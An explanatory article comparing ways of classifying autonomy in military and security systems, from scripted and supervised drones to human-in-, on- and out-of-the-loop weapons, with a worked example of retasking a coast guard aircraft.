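# Supervised, human-in-the-loop autonomous systems and other classes of autonomy in military and security use

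## What autonomy means in a military system

In the plainest sense, an autonomous system is a machine that performs a task by itself once a person has switched it on. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005), a study advising the US Navy and Marine Corps, traces military use to more than 60 years before its publication and lists torpedoes, cruise missiles, satellites and target drones as early examples. Military autonomous systems now include pilotless aircraft, uncrewed submarines, ground robots and automatic defences that protect bases and vehicles from incoming rockets.

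Very few autonomous military systems work without people, and writers often sort them into three classes by how much a human still decides after launch. The Council's classes are scripted, supervised and intelligent systems. The class matters for safety because it determines whether anyone can catch a machine's mistake before it does harm. It also matters for responsibility and law. The states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in 2019 that human responsibility for decisions on the use of force "must be retained" (Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2021), and a claim of responsibility is hard to assess without knowing which decisions the human made.

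### The parts of an autonomous vehicle system

A drone is only one part of the system that flies it. The National Research Council describes four parts, some of which are usually on the ground or aboard a ship.

The vehicle management system keeps the machine moving and under control. It contains the autopilot, guidance and navigation, and it carries out decisions made at higher levels. By 2005 this layer already ran mostly by itself.

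Above it, the mission management system works out what the vehicle should do next. A planning function chooses a sequence of actions meant to achieve the mission's goals. A sensing function combines data from the vehicle's sensors and outside sources into a digital map of threats, targets, terrain, obstacles and friendly forces. A monitoring function looks for faults in the vehicle, and a networking function manages the data links and shares information with other vehicles. The map and fault reports go to the planner, which checks whether the current plan still works and sends commands to the autopilot. Some of this work may happen in the third part, the command-and-control system, through which an operator or headquarters assigns missions and follows their progress.

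The fourth part is the human-system interface, meaning the screens, controls and messages through which people and machine exchange information. It connects to the vehicle by radio or satellite. The uplink carries commands, and the downlink carries the vehicle's status and sensor data. Sensor data needs far more capacity than commands. The National Research Council reports that the common data link, the standard US military link for imagery at the time, had an uplink of 200 kilobits per second and a downlink of up to 274 megabits per second, more than a thousand times as much.

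Two American drones of that period had all four parts but divided the work between people and machine very differently. The Predator was a surveillance aircraft that could also carry missiles. Operators flew it by hand during take-off and landing. It could fly itself between planned waypoints, but a person aimed the camera and pointed the laser at the target. The Global Hawk was a larger surveillance aircraft. Planners scheduled its route and the places to photograph in advance, and after one keystroke it taxied, took off, flew the mission, returned and landed by itself. Its "pilot" mostly exchanged messages with air traffic control and watched the status data.

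The boundary between flying the vehicle and running the mission has since become a commercial one. For its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside fighters, the US Air Force awarded separate contracts for air vehicles and mission software. Its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes this as "software sold separately". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, flight autonomy handles basic operation and safety, while mission autonomy is, in one officer's words, "essentially the pilot in the seat". During one flight, the manufacturer Anduril switched from another company's mission software to its own without landing. Flight autonomy and mission autonomy correspond closely to the Council's vehicle management and mission management.

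People are still involved. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026), drawing on the manufacturer's account, describes a flight of the rival YFQ-42A in which an operator on the ground sent mission commands to the aircraft for more than four hours and the software carried them out. The manufacturer called the mission semi-autonomous.

### Automation and autonomy

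Engineers commonly use "automation" for a machine that follows steps its designers laid down, and "autonomy" for one that copes with situations they did not foresee. *Autonomous Horizons*, a 2015 paper from the U.S. Air Force's chief scientist, makes a similar distinction between traditional automation, which can do only the specific actions it was built for, and an autonomous system, which pursues mission goals under uncertainty, for long periods, with little or no communication. But the paper also calls autonomy "well-designed and highly capable automation", and by that description the difference is one of degree.

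Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, attempts a stricter definition, in which autonomy is the capacity to achieve a set of goals without human intervention while adapting to changes in the environment. He divides it into five functions: interpreting sensor data, keeping an up-to-date model of the surroundings, choosing among goals, planning how to reach them, and adjusting one's own behaviour through learning or reasoning. An agent counts as autonomous if it performs at least one. A simple thermostat is only automated because it performs none of them. It reads a temperature that needs no interpretation and switches the heating on or off at two fixed values.

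Military usage is looser than either definition. The National Research Council counted every vehicle with no human onboard as an "autonomous vehicle", including the Predator even while a remote pilot lands it manually. The U.S. Air Force distinguishes autonomy from remote control, since a crewed aircraft may have fully autonomous functions and an uncrewed one may have hardly any. Anyone comparing two documents on "autonomous systems" therefore needs to check first whether "autonomous" means that no one is onboard or that the system can perform functions on its own.

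### Three dimensions of autonomy

*Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (Scharre, 2015) argues that much of the confusion about autonomy clears up if the word is understood to mean several different things. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, separates three dimensions: the command relationship between human and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision the machine takes over.

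The phrases about a "loop" come from the command relationship, and CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) defines three of them. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for a person to take a positive action before it continues. With a human on the loop, the machine does not wait, but a person can step in and stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and the person cannot intervene.

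A thermostat can illustrate all three. If it shows a message that the room is cold and leaves the heating off until somebody presses "yes", the human is in the loop. If it starts the heating itself while the householder sits beside it and can turn it off, the human is on the loop. If the householder then leaves for a week and has no way of reaching the thermostat from outside, it goes on switching the heating as before, but the human is out of the loop. The device is the same in the last two cases, and only the householder's ability to intervene has changed. An engineer therefore cannot establish the command relationship by inspecting the machine alone, because it also depends on where the operator is, what the operator can see and whether a command would arrive.

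Scharre calls the three relationships semiautonomous, human-supervised autonomous and fully autonomous. The second term is easy to confuse with the Council's "supervised system", which is broader. A supervised system relies on the judgement of an operator connected to it by a link, and that operator may be in the loop for one task and on the loop for another.

People also tend to distinguish machines by their complexity, using "automatic" for a simple mechanical response, "automated" for a system that follows more elaborate rules, and "autonomous" for one that learns or directs itself in ways that can't be predicted from its code. An old mechanical thermostat is automatic, a programmable one is automated, and one that learns the household's habits is autonomous. Self-driving cars are harder to classify. Scharre places them among the rule-based, automated systems, while Sifakis uses them as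 his most demanding case on the way to full autonomy. Scharre accepts that the categories have no clear boundaries and that people will disagree about any given machine, which is a good reason not to base legal or safety rules on them.

The remaining dimension is the type of decision, which the CNAS presentation calls the most important. A toaster and a landmine are both simple devices that work without anyone able to intervene once they have started, and one is more dangerous entirely because of what it does. A self-driving car may steer, brake and choose its route, but a person still picks the destination. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) applies the same reasoning to the use of force. It splits an attack into separate tasks, including finding and tracking possible targets, selecting the one to engage, timing the shot, homing in and detonating.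 A homing missile steers itself after launch, and in many cases nobody can call it back, so the human is out of the loop for the steering. But a person chose that particular target and fired at it, so the decision to attack was a human one.

The F-16, a crewed fighter, has a system that constantly checks whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. At the last possible instant, the system takes control, pulls the aircraft out and hands control back to the pilot. *Autonomous Horizons* lists this under full autonomy, with no human guidance and no ability to intervene, even though a pilot does the rest of the flying. It would be wrong to call the F-16 an autonomous aircraft on that basis, because the label applies only to this function.

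Scharre insists that the three dimensions are independent, and logically he is right, since a machine's intelligence doesn't determine whether it needs permission to act. In practice, designers have seldom varied them independently. The National Research Council's committee roughly estimated how much of the work a number of uncrewed vehicles did without an operator, and plotted this against the complexity of their missions. Several fell close to a single line, with the more autonomous vehicles taking on the harder missions. The committee attributed this pattern to design habit, since nothing forces autonomy and mission complexity to rise together. Its counterexamples were the thermostat, which is wholly autonomous at a trivial task, and the crewed fighter, which performs very complex missions with little autonomy.

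### Replanning and retasking

A mission's requirements are what commanders want done and the limits they set, such as objectives, priorities, areas and rules of engagement (the instructions on when and against whom force is allowed). Replanning means finding a new way to meet the same requirements after circumstances change. Retasking means giving the system new requirements while it is operating.

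When an uncrewed truck carrying supplies to a village comes to a fallen tree, its sensors can detect the obstacle and its planner can find another road. A good enough machine can do all of this replanning itself. But if the commander decides that a different village needs the supplies more, someone has to send the truck the new destination, because even perfectly working cameras can't detect that decision.

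Sifakis's account of planning helps show why better software does not remove the gap. He models the environment as a set of states joined by arrows. Some arrows are actions the machine can choose, and others are changes it cannot prevent. The goals mark one state as bad and another as the target. To plan, the machine searches for a part of this diagram that excludes the bad state, that no uncontrollable change can force it to leave, and within which its own choices lead to the target. If a road is blocked, an arrow disappears and the machine searches again with the same goals. A new order changes the goals themselves. A faster or deeper search will find better routes between the states, but it cannot detect that a commander now wants a different target state.

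However, Sifakis also gives autonomous agents a function for choosing among goals. A commander might instruct an uncrewed submarine to map a harbour, but to follow a hostile vessel instead if it hears one. The submarine could then switch from mapping to following without receiving a message. This is still not retasking, because the commander set both goals and their order of priority before launch. Such pre-set priorities can cover many foreseeable events, but they cannot account for the commander later changing their mind.

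A single message often both changes an aircraft's instructions and causes its software to replan. Shield AI, which supplies mission software for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, claims that its product can reroute an aircraft around no-fly zones, according to The Aviationist. The software only has to plan a route around a zone that is already in the aircraft's instructions, but if headquarters declares the zone during the flight, someone must send the new limit before the software can replan.

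Machines have had room to improve at replanning. In 2005 the National Research Council found that changing a plan after an unexpected event depended heavily on "humans in the loop" in the air, on land and at sea, though uncrewed submarines were somewhat ahead of the rest. The planning tools for naval aircraft produced detailed routes before take-off but could not keep up with events afterwards. NASA had already gone further with its Remote Agent software, which ran for several days aboard the Deep Space One probe, diagnosing failures and replanning the craft's activities. However, planners of that type could need hours to produce a large plan. Shield AI's claim suggests how far the field has advanced since then, but the company is describing its own product.

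People have not handed retasking over to machines in a comparable way. The Council's report states that even highly autonomous systems need humans to provide high-level objectives, set rules of engagement and supply operational constraints. Humans also do other work, such as interpreting sensor data, diagnosing faults and managing fuel, but the report forecasts that software will take over more of it. *Autonomous Horizons* argues for keeping people involved because autonomous systems cannot yet handle the full range of situations they will meet, and because military operations need command and control, "if only at a task/mission level". Technical progress weakens only the first reason. Scharre points out that even an aircraft that has lost all contact with its base operates within bounds that people set, on a mission that people chose. It has only the instructions it took off with until the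 link returns.

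## How the literature draws three classes

The National Research Council's three classes differ in who makes decisions after launch. In a scripted system, people have made them all beforehand. In a supervised system, an operator makes them over a communications link, and in an intelligent system, the software makes them. Other writers also sort military systems into three classes, but most focus on the choice of whom or what to attack. Their class names are similar to the Council's, but they can classify the same weapon very differently.

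### Scripted, supervised and intelligent systems

A scripted system follows a preplanned script with physical models built into it. The National Research Council gives smart bombs and guided weapons as examples and calls them "point, fire, and forget" systems, because no human interacts with them after release. These weapons may still use sensors. Scharre and Horowitz explain that many cruise missiles measure the ground below with a radar altimeter and compare it with an onboard map. Such a missile corrects its course throughout the flight, but only to stay on a route programmed before launch.

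Supervised and intelligent systems differ in four pairs of tasks, which the Council names planning and decision, sensing and perception, monitoring and diagnosis, and networking and collaboration. A supervised system automates some or all of the planning, sensing, monitoring and networking, but relies on an operator to decide between options, interpret what the sensors pick up, diagnose problems and collaborate with other systems. In an intelligent system, software does the operator's tasks too.

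In a supervised system, the operator makes judgments that the software makes in an intelligent system. For an uncrewed aircraft watching a road, these include whether a warm rectangular shape on camera is an army truck or a bus, and whether an engine temperature reading above the limit means the engine is failing or only the thermometer. They also include which of the planner's three routes home to take and, when a data link sends the aircraft's position to another aircraft, which of the two will keep watching the road.

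The supervised class is wide because the definition allows "some or all" of the routine work to be automatic. The Predator and the far more automated Global Hawk would both qualify. The technology of the time explains why the Council placed most conventional autonomous vehicles of 2005 in this class. Automatic target recognition worked poorly in bad light, bad weather and foliage. Built-in test equipment could detect a malfunction, but vehicles rarely changed their plans in response. The few vehicles that collaborated directly mostly exchanged positions to avoid collisions, often through a ground station with a person involved.

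Intelligent systems, the Council's most advanced class, may still have a human in the loop for an attack. The Council says autonomous systems need humans for some tasks, including authorising the use of weapons. An intelligent aircraft could therefore find a tank, identify it, plan an approach and then wait for a person's order to fire.

The three classes therefore do not run in order from most human control to least. A smart bomb has the simplest software and no human involvement after release, while a supervised drone has better software and a great deal of human involvement. Machines take over human work only in the step from supervised to intelligent systems.

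### Classes that depend on who chooses the target

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report that argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorts robotic weapons into the familiar classes of human in, on and out of the loop. It classifies them only by how much a human takes part in selecting targets and using force. A drone that flies, navigates and lands by itself therefore still counts as human-in-the-loop if a person has to give the order to fire.

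Scharre and Horowitz use the same three phrases but define them more exactly. The human is in the loop if a person decided to engage the specific targets or specific group of targets. If no person made that decision, the human is on the loop when controllers can monitor and halt the weapon, and out of the loop when they cannot.

By this test, a human can be in the loop even for a weapon that nobody can recall after launch. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. The submarine's crew had already found a ship and fired at it, and the microphones only corrected their aim. But a torpedo's class can depend on what launches it. An encapsulated torpedo mine, such as the PMK-2 in Russian and Chinese service, stays in the sea until a passing ship activates it, then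 releases a torpedo that pursues a target. No person has chosen that ship, so Scharre and Horowitz class the mine as a weapon with the human out of the loop.

Endurance can make the same difference. The HARM, an American missile that homes in on enemy radars, has a range of 90 kilometres and flies at more than 1,200 kilometres per hour, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. It has no time to search, so a pilot has to fire it at a particular radar. The Israeli Harpy also destroys radars, but it has a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres per hour, which gives it at least 2.7 hours to fly a search pattern over a wide area. Its operators launch it without knowing which radar it will hit, and the human is out of the loop. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a loitering weapon like this may have no better sensor or algorithm than a homing missile.

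A weapon's class can even depend on how its crew uses it. Some air-to-air missiles carry no data on a particular aircraft at launch. They fly to a point in space, activate a seeker and search for anything that matches their parameters. The pilot controls the choice of target by firing only when the intended targets will be the only ones in the seeker's view. At long range, the pilot never sees the target and has to judge from radar data, altitude, speed and electronic identification signals. "Human in the loop" here means that a person chose the target, even if that person knew little about it.

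Scharre and Horowitz's examples of the on-the-loop class are defensive systems, including the American Aegis and Patriot missile defences, the Dutch Goalkeeper gun and the Russian Arena, which protects vehicles. At least 30 countries had such systems in use or development by 2015. People set the rules in advance, the system engages incoming threats that fit those rules, and an operator watches and can stop it.

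The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 divides the classes in nearly the same way. In its 2012 text, which Scharre and Horowitz reproduce, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, and the definition explicitly covers some fire-and-forget homing munitions. The 2012 text also defines a human-supervised autonomous weapon, which the Department now calls "operator-supervised", as one whose operators can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable levels of damage occur, including when the weapon malfunctions.

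The directive treats operator-supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon, whereas Human Rights Watch's three classes are separate. Gubrud (2015) notes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a weapon is autonomous under the directive even if a human is monitoring it and could override it. Adding a stop button to an autonomous weapon therefore does not make it semi-autonomous.

Scharre and Horowitz accept the idea behind the directive but reword its definition. Some critics had argued that a homing missile "selects" its target when its seeker locks on, which would make autonomous weapons nearly three-quarters of a century old. To rule this out, Scharre and Horowitz define an autonomous weapon by the absence of a human decision about the specific targets. They also avoid saying that the weapon itself makes decisions, which keeps arguments about machine free will out of the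 definition.

Their wording does make homing missiles easier to classify. But they assume that autonomous weapons generally do not exist yet, and that a definition covering many existing weapons is almost certainly wrong. Someone who thinks existing homing weapons already give machines too much freedom would reject that assumption, and the definition cannot settle the disagreement because it is partly based on the same assumption.

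### How much the word "autonomous" demands

One usage in the ethics of war defines autonomy much more strictly. Under it, a drone is semi-autonomous if a person fires its missiles. Defences such as Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, are classed as automated because programmers decided in advance what they would fire at. An autonomous weapon would have to judge for itself whether killing someone is right or wrong, and no such weapon exists.

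This usage helpfully keeps attention on the people responsible. Somebody either fired the weapon or wrote the rules by which it fires, so an investigator knows where to start after a wrongful death. Its weakness is that it leaves the top class empty and groups very different weapons in the middle one. An anti-radar weapon that searches for hours without supervision and a ship's gun with a sailor standing next to it would both be classed as automated.

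CNAS (2015) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets on its own. It argues that autonomy does not require intelligence or free will. The computer Deep Blue, for example, plays chess on its own but is not self-aware. This definition seems more useful for safety, because a weapon can attack the wrong aircraft without a will of its own.

States and international organisations also disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects 12 of their definitions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. France counts only weapons with no human supervision at all and no communication or control link to the chain of command. The criteria in China's 2018 definition include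 that the device cannot be stopped once it has started and that it can learn beyond human expectations. The United Kingdom requires that the system can understand "higher-level intent and direction".

The ICRC's definition covers a defence gun that fires by itself while an operator stands ready to switch it off, but the French and Chinese definitions do not. Norway expressly excludes highly automatic weapons that work within tight limits of space and time. Taddeo and Blanchard argue that definitions focused on future machines distract from the weapons that armed forces already have or will soon acquire. Such definitions also weaken any promise to ban autonomous weapons, because a government can renounce machines that nobody can build while it continues to develop feasible ones.

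### Classes tied to the level of war

*High-Tech Defense Industries* (Reis, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) links its three modes to the levels at which armed forces make decisions. It assigns fully autonomous operation, in which the human has no control, to the tactical level, where units fight. It assigns partially autonomous operation, with some human control, to the operational level above that, and "smart autonomous decision-making" to the strategic level. Despite its name, this last mode leaves the decisions to people, and the software only advises them.

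They reason that soldiers follow well-defined orders, so tactical decisions are structured enough for a machine. They think strategic decisions should stay with people because these are new, have no set procedure and carry more responsibility. The scheme is therefore partly a recommendation about where defence companies should invest, while the other schemes mainly describe what a system does.

The evidence behind Reis and colleagues' classification is thin. In April 2021, they searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for documents containing both "defense industry" and "intelligent systems". They filtered the 153 results for English-language journal articles, checked their relevance, and kept 51, then added 11 others for a total of 62. A search limited to journal articles would miss reports such as those of the National Research Council and Human Rights Watch, which may be why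 they believed nobody had sorted these systems into modes before. They acknowledge that they have not tested their results empirically.

Their own examples also fit the scheme badly. They find it hard to imagine a weapon with the social and emotional ability to decide whether to kill a child carrying a gun. But a soldier would face that choice on the battlefield, the level at which machines have control under the scheme. They also find that drones can work at every level of war, so knowing the level is not enough to identify a particular drone's mode.

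### Two meanings of "supervised"

The word "supervised" causes the most confusion when people compare these schemes. In the Council's scheme, a supervised system relies on a human to make decisions. In Scharre and Horowitz's scheme and in US policy, a supervised weapon can attack without a human decision, but a human watches and can intervene.

One can tell the two apart by what happens when the operator does nothing. An armed drone does not fire, while a defence gun in automatic mode fires at whatever meets its rules. The drone is a supervised system in the Council's sense but would be semi-autonomous under US policy. The gun would be operator-supervised under US policy, although its operator does not make the decisions that the Council's definition assigns to a human.

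A defence minister's promise that the country will use only supervised weapons could be understood in two ways. A listener who knows the Council's scheme may conclude that a person will approve every attack beforehand, while one who knows the US directive may conclude that weapons will select their own targets while someone watches, without needing that approval.

Military planning documents contain the same ambiguity. Human Rights Watch quotes an American plan for ground vehicles that sets "supervised autonomy" as the current goal and full autonomy as the ultimate one. The phrase does not show whether the supervisor must approve anything. The US Air Force was clearer when it wrote that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. *Killer Robots* (Krishnan, 2009) appears to divide autonomy into pre-programmed, limited or supervised, and complete.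 These labels resemble the Council's, but the middle one alone does not show whether the human decides or only watches.

### Three weapons in six schemes

The table places three systems in each scheme. The guided bomb flies to a location that a person chose before release, and nobody can redirect it afterwards. The drone flies much of its route by itself but fires only on an operator's command. The close-in defence gun shoots at incoming missiles in automatic mode while an operator watches. An asterisk marks a placement that follows from a scheme's definitions but does not appear in its source.

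| Scheme and classes | What separates the classes | Guided bomb | Remotely supervised drone | Close-in defence gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Research Council: scripted, supervised, intelligent | Who decides, interprets and diagnoses after launch | Scripted | Supervised | No clear place* |
| Human Rights Watch: human in, on or out of the loop | Human involvement in selecting targets and using force | In the loop* | In the loop | On the loop by definition*, but called "automatic" |
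| Scharre and Horowitz: human in, on or out of the loop | Whether a person chose the specific targets and, if not, whether a person can halt the weapon | In the loop | In the loop | On the loop |
| US Directive 3000.09: semi-autonomous, operator-supervised, autonomous | Whether an operator selected the targets and, if not, whether an operator can intervene | Semi-autonomous* | Semi-autonomous* | Operator-supervised, a kind of autonomous weapon* |
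| Moral-judgement usage: semi-autonomous, automated, autonomous | Whether an operator, preset rules or the machine's own moral judgement determines the use of force | Semi-autonomous* | Semi-autonomous | Automated |
| Reis and colleagues: fully autonomous, partially autonomous, smart decision-making | Degree of human control, tied to the level of war | Unclear* | Partially autonomous* | Partially autonomous* |

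The drone is the easiest to place, because a person is involved both during the flight and in the decision to attack. The Council's scheme classifies the bomb differently from schemes concerned with targeting. The Council considers human involvement after release, and there is none. Scharre and Horowitz consider the decision to attack a particular target, which a person made before release.

Adding a data link can affect a weapon's classification under one of these tests but not the other. The Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile has a link through which operators can give it a new target in flight. By the Council's definitions, the link moves the missile from the scripted class towards the supervised one. By Scharre and Horowitz's, its class stays the same, because a person chooses the target with or without the link.

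The gun fits the Council's scheme worst. It is not scripted in the strict sense, because an operator can still interact with it. It is not clearly supervised either, because it does not need the operator to decide anything. "Intelligent" seems too strong a label for a machine that applies preset rules to radar tracks. The Council devised its classes for vehicles that carry out missions, and a gun fixed to a ship's deck has no such mission to plan.

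Even with clear definitions, some systems are hard to classify because the facts about them are disputed or missing. Human Rights Watch writes that South Korea's border sentry robot, the SGR-1, cannot fire without a human command. It also cites an engineering journal's report that the robot has an automatic mode in which it can make that decision itself. Scharre and Horowitz found the same conflict between sources. The human is in the loop on the first account but could be on the loop on the second. For Germany's Mantis, a set of automatic guns that protects bases, Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the operator who monitors it can also override it, so it is unclear whether the human is on or out of the loop.

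### When supervision is too weak to count

Human Rights Watch has three classes, but it counts weapons from two of them as fully autonomous: those with the human out of the loop, and those with a human nominally on the loop whose supervision is so limited that it makes no practical difference.

The reason is that Human Rights Watch wants the human to contribute judgement and compassion. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants. The organization argues that telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter takes an understanding of human intentions, which a robot lacks, and that compassion can restrain a soldier from killing. A person can exercise judgement and compassion only with enough time and information to think about the attack. A supervisor who cannot use the override button in time contributes neither, even though the weapon's description still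 includes a human supervisor.

The report's example of weak supervision is C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. According to an army publication, a human operator certifies the target. Peter Singer, a writer on military robotics whom Human Rights Watch quotes, describes the operator's role as a veto. Operators have half a second to use it, and few are willing to challenge what they see as the machine's better judgement.

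Human Rights Watch says that C-RAM and the Phalanx, the naval gun it came from, fall short of full autonomy, though they would seem to qualify. It considers them better described as automatic, a distinction it borrows from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. An automatic robot carries out a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment, like a robot arm painting a car, while an autonomous robot works in an open, unstructured environment and adjusts its movements to what its sensors detect.

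That distinction does not fit the Phalanx well. The sky around a warship is much less orderly than a car factory, and the gun has to find, track and hit whatever arrives. The US Navy describes the Phalanx as searching, evaluating, tracking and engaging autonomously. Human Rights Watch's stronger reason for treating these guns separately is that they are stationary, defensive and aimed at munitions, so they seem to pose less danger to civilians. That is a reason to worry less about them, but it does not affect how much control the operator has.

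Scharre and Horowitz see more value in a slow supervisor. They concede that the operator of a defensive system may be unable to prevent the first wrong engagement, but argue that the operator can stop the system before it makes more. The operator is also on the same ship, vehicle or base, and so can disable the hardware even if the software fails. The US definition of an operator-supervised weapon similarly requires that the operator be able to intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable.

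The disagreement is ultimately about how much harm the first mistake can do. An operator who switches off a gun a few seconds after it fires a burst at a flock of birds has prevented most of the possible harm, but reacting just as fast prevents almost none of it if the gun's first target is an airliner.

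## How a human decision changes the mission of a supervised system

The operator of a supervised vehicle can stop it or give it a new task, while the operator of a defence gun can do little more than stop it. Before the task can change, the vehicle must send information to a person and receive an order back. A mistake at any point in this exchange can leave the vehicle on the wrong mission.

Suppose an uncrewed coast guard aircraft is flying a planned route to look for illegal fishing when its camera picks up a small boat that isn't moving. The owner may be fishing with a line, or the engine may have failed. If the people aboard are in danger, the coast guard will want the aircraft to abandon its patrol, circle the boat and guide a rescue ship to it. Giving the aircraft this new objective would be retasking.

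### From the first report to the new route

The aircraft first has to detect the boat and report it. The downlink carries the camera picture and the boat's position, along with the aircraft's own position, fuel level and engine readings. If glare on the water hides the boat, nobody learns that there is a decision to make. The aircraft's readings about itself can also be wrong. The National Research Council describes software that catches some of these errors by comparing each sensor's reading with the value a mathematical model predicts. A large difference suggests a fault. The method can also reveal external problems, such as an uncrewed submarine getting caught in a net.

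Software onboard or at the ground station then filters the reports and proposes a response. It might mark the boat on the operator's map and offer two routes, one continuing the patrol and one turning back towards the boat. The filter will hide a drifting boat if it flags only moving vessels, and will bury it among false alarms if it flags every wave crest. The planner can also propose a route that is good for the wrong purpose. Because it was instructed to search for illegal fishing, it may recommend continuing the patrol, as circling one motionless boat would leave much of the area unsearched.

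The operator has to work out what the picture means. *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (Cook and Smallman, 2013) draws on interviews with 27 experts on uncrewed vehicles and divides the operator's work into monitoring, detecting, assessing and deciding. Assessing includes weighing the risk of changing the plan against the risk of keeping it, looking for alternative routes and checking how much time remains. For the motionless boat, the operator would want to know whether anyone has reported a boat missing, whether the aircraft has enough fuel to circle, and which waters would go unsearched. A wrong interpretation will send the aircraft to the wrong task even if every machine works perfectly.

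The person watching the camera feed may not have the authority to change the mission. Cook and Smallman distinguish a vehicle operator, a sensor operator and a mission commander, though one person sometimes fills more than one role. The sensor operator may be the best judge of whether the boat is adrift, while the commander knows whether a rescue ship is free and how much the fishing patrol matters. Consulting the commander takes time and adds another chance for error. If the sensor operator reports "a boat in distress" when the camera shows only a boat that isn't moving, the commander will treat a guess as a fact.

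Once the operator has chosen, someone has to turn the decision into a route, though the operator doesn't necessarily have to draw it. The National Research Council describes planning methods in which a person selects the upper levels of a plan and software fills in the rest, so the operator could order the aircraft to circle the boat and leave the turns, heights and timings to the software. The operator or the software then checks the new route against the fuel supply, closed airspace and other aircraft's routes before sending it over the uplink. The Council favours a close connection between a vehicle's planning software and the command system, partly because it helps headquarters keep vehicles out of each other's way. The route checks can't detect that the operator selected the wrong boat, and a poor link may delay or lose the order.

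The aircraft then acknowledges the order, loads the route and turns. An acknowledgement proves only that the message arrived. If the aircraft then rejects the route and the operator doesn't notice, the rescue ship may sail towards an aircraft that is still looking for illegal fishing. The operator therefore needs to see the aircraft change course and the boat come back into view. Testers can check this step separately. Before the YFQ-44A, Anduril's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, fired its first test missile, testers used a simulated environment to confirm that it carried out operator commands precisely, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*.

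The operator may reverse the decision after the aircraft's next report. If the closer picture shows a man calmly reeling in a fish, the operator can send the aircraft back to its patrol.

The US Navy demonstrated an exchange of this type in April 2003, during the exercise Fleet Battle Experiment Kilo. According to the National Research Council, an uncrewed submarine used video and radio sensors to detect surface threats and sent their type, location and bearing to a crewed submarine. The crewed submarine passed the information to the rest of the fleet and told the uncrewed one which surface contacts to find and identify next. These orders changed which contacts the uncrewed submarine looked for, but its job was still surveillance.

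### Supervision and remote piloting

Nobody in the coast guard example steered the aircraft. *Vehicle Control and Autopilot Requirements*, an undated set of briefing notes on uncrewed aircraft, shows how far an operator can intervene before supervision becomes piloting. It describes three modes of flight:

- In auto flight, the aircraft follows a program that people loaded before launch. If the mission goes as planned, nobody sends it a command. If the route has to change, an operator sends the change over the data link and the aircraft updates its program.
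- In directed flight, the operator intervenes immediately with a command such as "hold", "land" or "return to base", or with a new heading, speed or altitude. These commands override the program.
- In manual flight, someone controls the aircraft directly, for example with a stick and throttle. Manual commands override both of the other modes.

In auto flight, the coast guard operator only needed to update the route. If a helicopter suddenly appeared ahead, the operator might use directed flight to order a new altitude. Flying the aircraft around the helicopter by hand would be remote piloting.

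Frequent commands can blur the boundary between semi-autonomous operation and teleoperation. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) reproduces definitions of both from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In teleoperation, a person uses sensor feedback to control the machine's moving parts directly or to set it small goals continuously. In semi-autonomous operation, the machine can work by itself between human interactions. An operator who sends an aircraft a new waypoint every few seconds is therefore teleoperating it, even without touching a control stick.

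The most useful way to distinguish a supervised aircraft from a piloted one is by what it can do while the operator is busy with something else. A supervised aircraft continues its patrol, while a piloted one has nobody flying it. Radio traffic alone may not show whether a person or an autopilot on the ground is flying, because both send the same commands in manual flight. The briefing notes classify both cases as manual flight, although a computer does the flying in the second.

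### Four levels of operator control

The Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicle programme, which produced the experimental X-45 aircraft, used a four-level scale to describe how an operator and a vehicle share the mission. The US Air Force, Boeing and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran the programme. The table follows the scale as the National Research Council reproduces it, except for the last column, which is inferred from the definitions.

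| Level | What the system does | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual operation | Flies the vehicle | Directs and controls every mission function | No new mission action starts |
| 2. Management by consent | Recommends actions for selected functions and prompts the operator at key points | Provides information or decisions | The recommended action does not happen |
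| 3. Management by exception | Acts by itself when the operator would have too little time to respond, reports progress and refers exceptions to the operator | May override, alter, cancel or redirect actions within set time limits | The action goes ahead |
| 4. Fully autonomous | Acts by itself in the same circumstances and reports progress | Receives the reports | The action goes ahead |

The name "manual operation" for level 1 is misleading, because the vehicle still flies itself while the operator manages the mission. This differs from manual flight in the briefing notes. The scale's designers placed the vehicles of their time at level 2.

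Levels 3 and 4 are harder to tell apart. Both descriptions use the same words for automatic action, but level 3 also lets the operator override the system and refers exceptions to a human. Level 3 seems contradictory, since the system acts when the operator has too little time to intervene, yet the operator may override it. One possible explanation is that some actions can be undone. An aircraft might have to turn away from a threat before anyone can respond, but the operator could still cancel the detour a few seconds later.

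### Consent and exception at work

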